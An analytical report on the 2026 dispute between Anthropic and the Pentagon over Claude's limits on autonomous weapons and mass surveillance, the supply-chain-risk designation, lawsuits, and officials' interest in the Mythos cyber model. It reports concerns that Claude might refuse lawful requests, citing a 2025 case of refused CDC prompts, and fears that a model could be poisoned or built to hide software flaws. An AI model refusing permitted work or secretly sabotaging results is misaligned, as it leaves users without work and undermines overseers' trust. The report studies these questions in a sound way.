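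Anthropic also wanted to influence how the government handles powerful AI models. *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'* (Rogelberg, 2025) reported that in November 2025 Amodei called for more regulation of AI and said the heads of technology companies should make fewer of the decisions about its future. After the ban, he told CBS News that Anthropic was considering what Congress could do about autonomous weapons and surveillance. Mythos gave the company a more immediate reason to talk to the White House, because Anthropic was deciding for itself who could use a model that might help hackers attack banks or government networks. The shared priorities in its statement after the meeting are consistent with wanting to influence policy, but they do not show what Amodei proposed.

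### Whether a private company has a mandate to set limits

The most obvious objection to Anthropic's stand is that nobody elected the company. Americans choose a president and a Congress to decide how to fight wars and gather intelligence, and they can vote those officials out but not Amodei. Michael, the Pentagon's lead negotiator, called the company's limits "not democratic". Jo Ling Kent of CBS News raised the same objection when she interviewed Amodei, saying that Boeing builds military aircraft but does not tell the military what to do with them.

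Amodei replied that a private company can choose what it sells. He said the Pentagon could buy from another company if it disliked Anthropic's terms, and that he would have respected that decision. But he objected to the government punishing Anthropic and interfering in its business with other companies. *Anthropic and the DoW*, a commentary on the dispute, similarly argued that the Pentagon was entitled to end the contract but had no reason to go further.

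Amodei also denied that Anthropic wanted any part in military decisions. He said its two exceptions concerned broad areas of use, while operations were for the military to run. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company added in an April court filing that it has no "kill switch" to turn Claude off once the Pentagon has deployed it. This is a good answer to the fear that the company might interfere during a mission. It does less to reassure a commander who worries that the model will refuse an order because of its training, since such a refusal would not require anyone at Anthropic to act.

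Amodei responded to the comparison with Boeing by arguing that generals understand aircraft reasonably well, but AI is new and changing very fast, so for now its developers know best what it can do reliably. Kent asked whether Congress would ever catch up. Amodei said it would need to do so only once, because there were few important issues. Until then, he said, Anthropic had to "draw a line in the sand", although he agreed that leaving such questions to a private company and the Pentagon was not tenable in the long term.

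Anthropic's best argument is its right to refuse to sell for a particular purpose, because refusing requires no mandate and leaves the government free to make its own policy. But the argument is weaker when the government has no substitute ready. Claude was then the only model on the military's classified systems, and Amodei said officers had told him that losing it would set them back by six to twelve months or more. During that time, Anthropic's terms would have restricted policy in practice. Its offer to keep supplying Claude during a transition reduced the problem, but the two restrictions would still have applied.

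The objection is stronger against the surveillance limit than the weapons limit. Anthropic can reasonably claim to know whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon, but it has no special authority to decide that a lawful form of surveillance is wrong. Members of Congress who knew about the data purchases had not banned them. Amodei treated this inaction as a delay, but one could also read it as a choice. Anthropic refused to supply the tool, but it did not try to prevent the government from buying or analysing the data by other means. Lin's ruling did not settle who was right about the limits. According to Fortune (2026), she said in March that it concerned the government's response to Anthropic and not the public policy debate about the limits.

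### Negotiating while suing

Amodei's visit to the White House may also have made Anthropic look less sincere about defending a principle in court, because he was seeking a political understanding with people on the other side of the case. Anthropic had accused the government of illegal retaliation less than six weeks earlier. Bessent was a named defendant in his official capacity, and so was the Executive Office of the President, which includes Wiles' office. An unnamed US official took a cynical view of the approach, telling Axios, "They're using this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government."

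Anthropic had always presented the lawsuit as compatible with negotiation. In a 5 March statement, Amodei announced that the company would go to court and described recent conversations with the Pentagon as productive. He had told CBS News a week earlier that he still wanted an agreement but was "not gonna move on those red lines". In its complaint, Anthropic called the lawsuit a last resort. It sued to undo the punishment, and a settlement could have done that without requiring it to accept "all lawful uses".

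The charge of inconsistency would be strong if Anthropic had dropped either restriction to gain access to the government. There is no public evidence that it did, unless Trump's vague remark about "shaping up" counts.

A more plausible drawback is that Anthropic became more careful about criticising the administration. When CBS News asked Amodei twice whether the government had abused its power, he called its actions "retaliatory and punitive" but would not call them an abuse of power, and he later said he did not want to make the matter about this administration. His apology for the leaked message in March was also conciliatory. These may have been his honest views, and good manners would explain much of his restraint. But Anthropic was asking the courts to protect its freedom to disagree with the government while it had strong commercial reasons to disagree more quietly.

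## The Pentagon's position: suppliers must allow all lawful uses

The Pentagon argued that Congress, the courts and the military's own chain of command already decide what the armed forces may do, and that a software company should not add its own rules. Officials could make this argument without defending either of the uses Anthropic prohibited. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell objected to a supplier deciding which uses to allow, but Fortune (2026) quoted him in February as saying that the military had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

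### Hegseth's January directive

Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January 2026 went well beyond contract wording and set out the Department of War's aim to become an "AI-first" force. One of its seven main projects would build AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

Hegseth told his staff to treat military AI as a race and to weigh risks as if the country were at war. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that a model may do something its makers and users did not intend. He wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release and made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. A new "Barrier Removal Board" could waive any requirement not set by statute.

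The "any lawful use" clause fits this plan. Hegseth also wanted the Pentagon to be able to swap one company's model for another's quickly, which is harder if each model has its own list of forbidden uses. An officer planning an operation would have to know which model was running and what its maker had ruled out, and check again after each swap. With the same clause in every contract, the officer would need to know only the law and the Pentagon's own rules.

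### Michael's case against exceptions

Emil Michael took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025 and read the contracts it had signed. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that he found 25 pages of "things I can't do", including planning strikes with missiles or bombs. Fortune (2026) quoted his complaint that a company could not sell AI to the department and then refuse to "let it do Department of War things".

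Anthropic dropped most of those terms during the talks, so they do not explain why the talks failed. Michael's better argument was about allowing exceptions one by one. He described scenarios he had put to the company. In one, hundreds of drones descend at night on a base where everyone is asleep, and an AI system could destroy them with a laser. Anthropic agreed to an exception. In another, hypersonic missiles are 90 seconds away and no human can react in time. According to Michael, Anthropic thought that might be an exception too.

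Shooting down a drone or a missile need not kill anyone, so it is debatable whether a ban on *lethal* autonomous warfare covered these cases. This uncertainty helps Michael's argument, because the two sides had to negotiate over whether soldiers could defend themselves in two fairly obvious situations, and the next one might be something nobody had thought of. Michael said in an Associated Press report that SecurityWeek published, "I can't predict for the next 20 years" what the military might use AI for. He said this was when the Pentagon began to insist on "all lawful use".

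Michael also claimed that Anthropic had told the Pentagon to call the company whenever it needed an exception. Anthropic called his account "patently false", and he replied that 20 people in the room could confirm it. In a court declaration, he said the meeting took place on 4 December 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operational decisions beyond its usage terms. Amodei repeated on 24 February that the military could use Claude to automate missile defence, according to Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*. Michael's general objection to exceptions doesn't depend on whether Anthropic told the Pentagon to call.

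### Who may limit a lawful order

The president commands the US armed forces, and Congress funds them and makes rules for them. Officers must obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones, and a court martial can try them if they don't. A supplier has no role in this arrangement. Hegseth wrote on 27 February that Anthropic wanted "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". In April the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, wrote that "military authority and operational control" belonged to the president and the Pentagon, as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

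"Veto" is too strong a word for a contract term that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, but the term could still restrain commanders. A commander who wanted to use Claude in a lawful way that the contract prohibited would have to give up that use or knowingly breach the agreement. If the terms were ambiguous, the commander would need a lawyer's opinion on what Anthropic had meant, perhaps in the middle of an operation.

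The legal scholar Joel Thayer, who filed a brief on the Pentagon's side, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objected to the uncertainty created when a supplier the military depends on "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". His objection is a more careful and more convincing version of Hegseth's complaint.

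The argument depends on the law being a real check on the Pentagon. In practice, the Pentagon's own lawyers usually decide first whether an operation is lawful, and a court may never hear about a secret one. So "all lawful uses" can mean, at least for some time, all uses the Pentagon considers lawful, though that doesn't give Anthropic a better claim to decide.

### A model that might refuse

The Pentagon also worried about Claude itself. The D.C. Circuit described how Anthropic trains the model to follow a "constitution", principles that include avoiding harm and respecting privacy and political freedom. A commander would want to know in advance whether such a model might refuse a lawful order. Michael argued on CNBC that policy preferences built into a model could leave the military with ineffective equipment, according to Outlook Business' *Pentagon Defends US Govt’s Decision to Label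 Anthropic as ‘Supply Chain Risk’*.

The government's lawyers repeatedly cited an example from 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. The agency was using Anthropic's commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Nothing in the court record suggests that anyone at the agency suspected malice. Public health work is very different from combat, but the Pentagon could reasonably point out that a customer may not learn that Claude will refuse a request until it needs the answer.

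Michael also feared deliberate interference. He said on a podcast that a rogue developer could "poison the model", Fortune (2026) reported. He told Pirate Wires that the talks changed after the Maduro raid, when he thought Anthropic was implying that it might withdraw Claude or add a new guardrail if it disliked how the military had used Claude. Anthropic called this account false too.

Michael's memorandum justifying the designation contained a similar warning, but the government's lawyers later backed away from it. Once Claude is running on Pentagon systems, Anthropic cannot access it, and the model does not change on its own. To change its behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a new version, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers would test before use.

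But the military cannot use an old version forever. The appeals court's majority wrote that it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Each new version gives Anthropic another chance to shape what Claude will and won't do. If the Pentagon insists on new models within 30 days of release, its testers will have little time to find an unwelcome change, so it will depend more on its suppliers' good faith.

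That is true of every supplier, though. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its lawyers said Anthropic was different because the Pentagon could not trust a company that had become increasingly hostile in the press. Distrust can be a sensible reason to choose another supplier, but the government was no longer claiming a technical danger specific to Claude.

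### What the existing rules require

No US statute bans autonomous weapons in general. The main rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023, according to the citation in OpenAI's contract. Under the directive, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every attack, and what counts as "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the circumstances. Developers must test these weapons rigorously under realistic conditions. Senior officials must review most fully autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them.

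The directive exempts some defensive systems from the senior review, including supervised ones that protect a staffed base against sudden or overwhelming attacks. Michael's drone swarm example fits this exemption closely. The Pentagon could therefore say that it had already written a rule for the problem, while Anthropic was deciding on an exception during a meeting.

However, the directive is a policy that the Pentagon can change without asking Congress. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review when the military need is urgent. Hegseth's January memorandum listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where his staff should remove obstacles. It is unclear whether his Barrier Removal Board could waive the weapons directive, and there is no public sign that it has tried. But a supplier that agrees to "all lawful uses" has no contractual protection if the Pentagon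 later loosens its own rules.

More laws govern surveillance. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally requires a special court's approval before the government wiretaps people inside the country for intelligence purposes. Executive Order 12333 restricts what intelligence agencies may collect and keep about Americans, and the Posse Comitatus Act limits the use of troops for domestic policing. These rules support Parnell's claim that mass surveillance is illegal, if he meant tapping everyone's phones.

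Michael's argument was weaker on data that the government buys, which was what worried Amodei. He did not deny that the Pentagon bought such data. He told Pirate Wires that AI companies also "buy databases" and "scrape the internet at mass scale", and he thought it "nuts" that they could do this and he could not. But an AI company cannot arrest anyone, so the comparison leaves out much of what people fear from government surveillance. Michael also said that spying on Americans was "not our business", since the Pentagon was neither the FBI nor the Department of Homeland Security. That assurance covered only the Pentagon's current intentions, and Anthropic had asked for a limit that would hold if they changed.

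### What OpenAI and other suppliers accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired, and published extracts the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. The contract nevertheless lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". The Decoder reported a backlash from OpenAI's users, who pushed Claude to the top of the App Store. On 2 March, OpenAI announced additional wording on surveillance.

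| Subject | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | All lawful uses except two | "All lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The model may not "independently direct" them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
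| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even if lawful | No intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws"; the ban covers purchased personal data (added 2 March) |
| Other high-stakes decisions | No separate exception | The model may not make decisions for which the same rules require human approval |
| Pentagon intelligence agencies | Foreign intelligence work allowed | No use by agencies such as the National Security Agency without a new agreement (announced 2 March) |
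| Control after delivery | Anthropic cannot reach or alter the model | OpenAI supplies the model only through the cloud, runs its own safeguards and can update them |

The clauses on weapons differ most. Anthropic's restriction applies whatever the Pentagon's policy is, while OpenAI's applies only where some other rule already requires human control. OpenAI said the contract fixed the relevant laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so later changes could not loosen the limits. The published wording only partly supports this, because it cites the directive by date in the sentence on testing but gives no date for the "Department policy" that requires human control. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) points to the words "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law" in the same clause.

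OpenAI also argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which its cloud-only contract does not allow. This is a more practical safeguard, but a weapon with a reliable data link could in principle use a model in a distant data centre.

The two companies' terms on surveillance are much closer. OpenAI's additional wording covers commercially acquired data, the gap in the law that Amodei had complained about. It is broader than Anthropic's restriction in one respect, because it also covers deliberate monitoring that falls short of mass surveillance. But a government lawyer might be able to argue that the phrase "consistent with applicable laws" means the clause forbids nothing the law permits. Even so, the Pentagon agreed to name a particular kind of surveillance in a supplier's contract, which makes it harder to argue that any such clause would be unworkable.

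The row on technical control is the most awkward for the Pentagon. OpenAI kept the right to run and update classifiers, programs that can detect prohibited uses, and said it could check independently whether the Pentagon had crossed its red lines. It also has security-cleared staff working with the government. Anthropic had no comparable access once it had delivered Claude. If the Pentagon's main fear was that a supplier might interfere during an operation, it accepted more of that risk from OpenAI than from Anthropic. The Pentagon's best answer is that OpenAI had less reason to interfere because it had agreed to use the law as the standard, but this again depends on trust.

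OpenAI told the government that the Pentagon should not treat Anthropic as a security risk. It also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company, and said it did not know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal.

OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted the Pentagon's general demand, according to an Associated Press report in The Republic. Google's agreement allows "any lawful government purpose", according to a Reuters report in Hiru News, *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies*. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements for its classified networks with SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, the Miami Herald reported. Oracle later became the eighth company. The agreed standard was "lawful operational use", according to DW.

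The Pentagon said that having several suppliers would help it avoid depending on any one, according to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026). That was a sensible lesson from its reliance on Claude. But these companies are not all the same kind of alternative to Anthropic. Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker, and Amazon and Oracle mostly sell computing services. Reflection makes open models, which customers can usually run and modify themselves, so Reflection would have little opportunity to interfere after delivery.

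Most of the terms remain secret. In July, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, complained that the Pentagon had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails". Google or the others may have obtained limits like OpenAI's, or none at all. Their signatures are useful evidence for Michael that large AI companies could accept the Pentagon's demand, but they do not show how much each company gave up.

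### Why the Pentagon did not just buy from someone else

Even if Hegseth and Michael were right to reject Anthropic's terms, they could have simply stopped buying Claude. Hegseth had told Amodei that he had many other vendors, and Amodei had offered to help with a switch. The argument about lawful orders doesn't require the government to call a company a security risk. Judge Lin wrote in August that the Pentagon could have used its ordinary purchasing powers to remove Claude, with Anthropic's cooperation.

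The government replied that ordinary purchasing powers would not deal adequately with Anthropic as a subcontractor. This is a serious answer because the military used Claude largely through Palantir. If the Pentagon had only cancelled its own agreement with Anthropic, the model would have remained inside other companies' products, and officials might not have known which ones. The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and avoid the delay and expense of a "granular inquiry into every possible use of Claude" by each main contractor.

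The answer is a better reason for keeping Claude out of contractors' military products than for the designation. The Pentagon could have tried writing a requirement into its contracts with Palantir and others. That might have been slow, but Lin found nothing in the record to explain why lesser measures would fail. Michael's memorandum also had not cited Anthropic's role as a subcontractor as a reason for the designation.

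The government's lawyers also said the § 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. They said the Pentagon could forbid this separately. The gap is odd if the Pentagon feared that Anthropic would sabotage its systems.

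The six-month phase-out is weaker evidence against the Pentagon. Gizmodo reported that Andrew Ross Sorkin of CNBC asked Michael why the military was not removing Claude immediately if it was a genuine risk. A military that relies on a product during a war may have good reason to replace it gradually, even if it distrusts the maker.

The designation also changed the bargaining position of every other supplier. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting in the D.C. Circuit, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". CCIA, a technology industry association, likewise objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling increased uncertainty for contractors. Hegseth could fairly cite the companies that accepted "any lawful use" as evidence that his demand was reasonable,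 but those that signed in May had already seen Anthropic refuse and be designated.

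## The White House's position and the officials who distrusted Anthropic

Few agencies outside the Pentagon had any stake in its dispute with Anthropic. An unnamed administration official told Axios in April that "every agency except War wants to" use the company's models. The official gave the example of the Department of Energy, which doesn't care who sets limits on weapons but has the power grid to protect: "You're worried about the Chinese attacking the energy grid. So you want Anthropic." Nobody had surveyed the agencies, so the official probably didn't mean "every" literally.

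Other officials thought Anthropic was manipulating the government, and some had held that view since long before Mythos. The White House published no policy on the company in April, so its aims must be inferred from officials' actions and their mostly anonymous statements.

### Bessent and the banks

Bessent's motive is the best documented. A week before Anthropic released Mythos, he and Vice President JD Vance questioned Amodei and other technology executives about the security of AI models and the response to cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), which relayed a CNBC report. About a month earlier, Bessent had announced that the Treasury was dropping Anthropic's products.

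On 7 April, the day of the Mythos announcement, Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of the largest US banks to the Treasury at short notice. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) named the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among them. Regulators class all the summoned banks as systemically important, meaning trouble at one could spread to the rest of the financial system. Anthropic said Mythos could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Banks share much of this software, so one unknown flaw could expose several at once.

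Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the concern was about the financial system and unrelated to the administration's feud with Anthropic. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Mythos AI Model Strikes Fear in Trump Administration, U.S. Banks* (2026) quotes a Treasury spokesperson as saying that Bessent wanted to begin "planning and coordination" on AI.

The Treasury's chief information officer, Sam Corcos, hoped to get Mythos within days to search the department's own systems for vulnerabilities, and he told his security staff to prepare for attacks that used powerful AI, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Department Wants Access to Anthropic’s Mythos*.

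*The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Bessent went on to lead the administration's response to the model. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) cited unnamed officials who said he thought Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was too slow to address the risks to banks and infrastructure. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved. None of this shows that Bessent had sided with Anthropic on weapons or surveillance, since he could agree with the Pentagon and still want the banks to fix their software.

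### Wiles and a dispute that had become a nuisance

Wiles is a political strategist who did not usually deal with AI policy, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). The Trump adviser who complained of "drama" made her task sound like cleaning up a mess among colleagues. Axios reported that others in the administration wanted the fight to end so they could use Anthropic's tools. As chief of staff, Wiles had reason to settle the dispute whoever was right, because many agencies wanted the company's products and officials did not know what they were supposed to do after Lin's ruling.

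Later accounts suggest that she was also worried about the technology. In June, Axios wrote that she had been receptive to Bessent's warnings about the financial system and had helped reopen contact with the company. Politico published an unnamed official's description of her as "very much concerned" about the risks, which The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump’s Sudden U-Turn* relayed. She could easily have had both motives. But these accounts appeared after the visit, when officials were arguing over AI policy and had reasons to present her as an ally, so they are weaker evidence of her thinking on 17 April.

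### Civilian agencies and the fear of falling behind

The Energy Department and the Treasury help protect the electricity grid and the financial system, much of which belongs to private companies. They could use Mythos to find where companies and local governments were vulnerable to attack and help them prepare. CISA does similar work across many industries, and before the visit Axios listed it among the agencies already testing the model. That appears to have been wrong, since Axios reported on 21 April, citing two sources, that CISA had no access and that Anthropic had only briefed it.

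CISA had also lost more than a third of its workforce, and Trump had proposed cutting its budget by up to $707 million. A model that finds flaws quickly would appeal to a short-staffed agency, although the agency would still need people to check the findings and get the flaws fixed.

Meanwhile, around 40 organisations had access to Mythos, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, and Britain's AI Security Institute had tested it. JPMorgan could use the model to look for weaknesses in its own systems, while the Treasury was warning banks about Mythos and still asking for access.

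A source close to the negotiations told Axios that it would be "grossly irresponsible" for the government to go without the new model, and "a gift to China". The source may have represented either the government or Anthropic, which would have had a commercial interest in making this argument. But some federal officials had privately made a similar argument before Mythos was announced. Axios reported in March that they believed Anthropic was a large part of the reason the United States was probably six to twelve months ahead of China in using AI for national defence.

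According to Boak and O'Brien, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark expected other companies to have similar systems within a few months, and Chinese developers to follow a year to a year and a half later with equally capable models that anyone could download. If he was right, agencies had limited time to repair their software before their adversaries could search it for flaws just as well. His forecast also weakened Anthropic's bargaining position, because an agency that could wait a few months might get a comparable model from a company the president liked better.

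### The plan to leave the Pentagon out

The officials who wanted Mythos favoured letting civilian agencies work with Anthropic while the Pentagon kept its designations and continued fighting in court. Clark publicly described much the same idea four days before the meeting. He called the Pentagon matter "a narrow contracting dispute" that should not get in the way of Anthropic's concern for national security, according to Claw Times, which quoted Reuters.

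The attraction was that nobody had to back down over the use restrictions. Axios pointed out that most of the Pentagon's objections did not apply to non-military work. That is clearly true of the restriction on weapons but less clear for the one on surveillance. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security are civilian agencies, and a ban on mass surveillance of Americans could matter more to them than to the Pentagon.

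The White House could let federal agencies use Mythos, as some had already asked to do. Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, told departments in an email that the Office of Management and Budget was arranging safeguards "before potentially releasing a modified version of the model to agencies", according to iTnews' *White House to give US agencies Anthropic Mythos access*. He gave no date and did not promise access, so the White House could also make Anthropic wait.

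Anthropic could offer the administration the model and early information about future ones. Clark said the company would talk to the administration "about the next models as well". Anthropic could in theory refuse access, since it chose who joined Project Glasswing, but refusing would have undermined its claim to care about national security and proved the Pentagon's point about unreliable suppliers.

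Anthropic may already have made one concession. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said on Fox News on 10 April that Anthropic had agreed to hold back Mythos from the public "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic presented the limited release as its own decision. Hassett may have been giving the government too much credit, but he was a senior White House official describing Anthropic as cooperative a week before Amodei's visit.

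The Pentagon kept some leverage because Anthropic wanted both designations removed, and giving civilian agencies access would remove neither. But the standoff also hurt the military, which was still using Claude under older terms that both sides considered too restrictive and was not receiving the latest updates, a source told Axios in late April.

### The charge that Anthropic profits from fear

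The unnamed official who said Anthropic was using Mythos to find "friendly ears" added, "They're succeeding." The official also accused the company of "fear tactics" for warning how much the model could help hackers. Despite distrusting Anthropic's motives, the official told Axios that the government had "a responsibility to evaluate every model", including Mythos.

Clark answered that "the government has to know about this stuff". The timing partly supports him. Anthropic was privately warning officials in March that its next models would make both attacks and defences much stronger, and one official told Politico that the government had known about Mythos since February. Officials would have had a better grievance if Anthropic had kept quiet. Still, the warnings could be sincere and also help Anthropic, which was supplying a tool against the danger it described at a time when it badly needed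 allies in Washington.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as Trump's AI and crypto "czar" until earlier in 2026, had made a broader version of the charge. In October 2025 he responded to an essay in which Clark called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", as quoted by 404 Media. Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*) and called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

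Regulatory capture occurs when a company gets the government to write rules that serve its interests. Sacks's theory is that Anthropic frightens the public, frightened legislators pass laws, and the laws impose costs that large companies can afford but start-ups can't. He could cite some of Anthropic's actions in support. The company had opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws and supported SB 53, a California law that makes large developers publish their safety procedures. It later gave $20 million to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that backs candidates who favour regulating AI.

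Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company and the administration were "extremely lined up" in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. eWeek's *White House and Anthropic Clash Over AI Regulation* reported that he asked whether Sacks had published his own proposal for federal regulation.

A week after Sacks's post, Amodei (2025) replied more fully in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Amodei said Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups, which were among its most important customers. The company would have preferred one federal standard to many state laws, but thought AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. The Senate had rejected the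 ban on state laws by 99 votes to 1. Amodei also argued that selling American chips to China threatened America's lead far more than a law covering only the largest companies.

The exemption is a strong answer on SB 53, because a law that binds Anthropic but spares start-ups is a poor way to crush small competitors. It does not fully answer the complaint about a "frenzy". If many states pass different laws, some will have no such exemption, and Anthropic helped keep that possibility open by opposing the ban. But this does not show that the company's fears are a pretence.

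Sacks took Mythos seriously. On the *All-In* podcast in April, he said that whenever Anthropic scared people, one had to ask, "Is this part of their Chicken Little routine? Or is it real?" On cyber risk, he gave the company credit and said "this is more on the real side". He argued, without relying on trust in Anthropic, that as models get better at writing code, they also get better at finding bugs and then at combining several into a working attack. He did not withdraw what he had said about the company's motives. But because he was one of Anthropic's most influential critics, his concession made it harder for others in the administration to dismiss Mythos as marketing.

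### Politics and personnel

Some of the hostility was about who worked at Anthropic and what they thought of Trump. Fox News, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that before the 2024 election Amodei had compared Trump on Facebook to a "feudal warlord". In the message to staff that leaked in March, he suggested that the company was in trouble partly because it had not offered "dictator-style praise". Fox News also reported that Anthropic's early investors included Democratic donors, such as the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and that its staff included former Biden administration officials. One of them, Tarun Chhabra, leads Anthropic's national security policy work.

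By mid-2025, the hiring had "aggravated" people working on AI in the Trump administration, according to Varnham O'Regan's *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach*. Anthropic had spent months looking for someone to run its government relations before it came close to choosing a Republican.

Sacks treated Anthropic's hiring as part of his argument about regulation. On 1 March 2026, two days after Trump's order, he pointed out that Anthropic had hired the people behind Biden's AI policy, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy group. The group cited the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that the Biden administration had meant to confine AI to a few large companies under government control. If Andreessen's account is right, it looks suspicious that the officials responsible then joined one of those companies, but the account is his own, and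 former officials often take jobs in the industry they used to oversee.

Amodei had answered most of this in October. He wrote that Anthropic hired Republicans and Democrats for their competence, as every large AI company did, and that its advisory council included former senior Trump officials. He had attended an energy summit with Trump and praised the president's AI plan. He responded to the charge that Claude was politically slanted by citing a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which found one of Anthropic's models less biased than most competitors' models.

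These replies answer the charge of partisanship better than they answer the personal insult. An official who knew what Amodei had written about Trump could reasonably doubt his goodwill, but that doubt is irrelevant to whether Claude is safe to use. Some officials also seem to have simply enjoyed the punishment. Axios reported that people in the administration who saw Anthropic's leaders as "woke doomsters" had "relished" designating the company. Some of the same people considered its tools the best available for national security.

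### Calling a supplier a risk and asking for its best model

By mid-April, government lawyers were defending the claim that Anthropic's products endangered national security, while several departments were trying to get Mythos, its most powerful model. These positions were arguably incoherent. The designation implied a danger of sabotage, and anyone who believed this of Anthropic should have feared Mythos more than Claude. Mythos examines an agency's software for flaws and produces a list of ways to break in. A hostile maker could design it to leave some flaws off the list, or try to obtain the list for itself.

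CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, argued that the Pentagon's real complaint was that Anthropic would not comply, which made the designation "less a security judgment than a negotiating tactic". On that reading, the agencies that wanted Mythos had not taken the security finding at face value. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said the government should be "cultivating, not damaging" its relationship with the company, according to MeriTalk.

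Emil Michael gave the best answer for the administration. On 1 May he told CNBC that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk but that Mythos was "a separate national security moment", as DW reported. Soon afterwards he said at a security conference that the company was "not going to be a vendor" to his department, but that the government would still use Mythos to find and patch vulnerabilities, as it would with OpenAI's models. He called this "sort of a different category".

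An agency can test a dangerous product without trusting the company that made it, and may have to if its enemies will soon have something similar. Engineers can check each flaw the model reports before they change anything, but a commander who relies on Claude during an operation can't check its work first and may have no substitute if it refuses. Michael's original alarm was about this kind of dependence. According to Fortune, he was shocked to learn how heavily the military relied on Anthropic.

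His distinction works well if the government merely doubts that Anthropic would be a dependable supplier in wartime, but less well if it suspects sabotage, because engineers who check the flaws Mythos lists will not learn which ones it left out. The distinction also does not support Trump's order, which covered agencies that do not fight wars.

The National Security Agency is the hardest case because it is part of the Pentagon and, two sources told Axios, was using Mythos by the time of the visit. Michael's distinction would cover this if the agency was only looking for security flaws in its own networks, as most other users were. But Axios could not establish how the agency was using the model, and one source said other parts of the Pentagon were using it too.

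## Whether the government needed Mythos

The officials who wanted an exception for Mythos assumed that it could do something other models could not. In April 2026, it could turn software flaws into working attacks, which other models could not do. It is less clear that Mythos was much better at finding the flaws, which is most of what an agency needs to protect its own systems.

### Why one skill serves attack and defence

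A vulnerability is a mistake in software that an outsider can use to crash a program, read its data or take control of it. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the mistake. A zero-day vulnerability is one the software's developers do not yet know about, so they have had zero days to fix it. Even an organisation that installs every update promptly has no patch for it.

Attackers and defenders look for these mistakes in much the same way. They read the code, guess where it might fail and test the guess. A working exploit is useful to defenders too, because it proves that the flaw is real and shows how much harm it could do. They differ only afterwards, when defenders report the flaw and attackers keep it secret.

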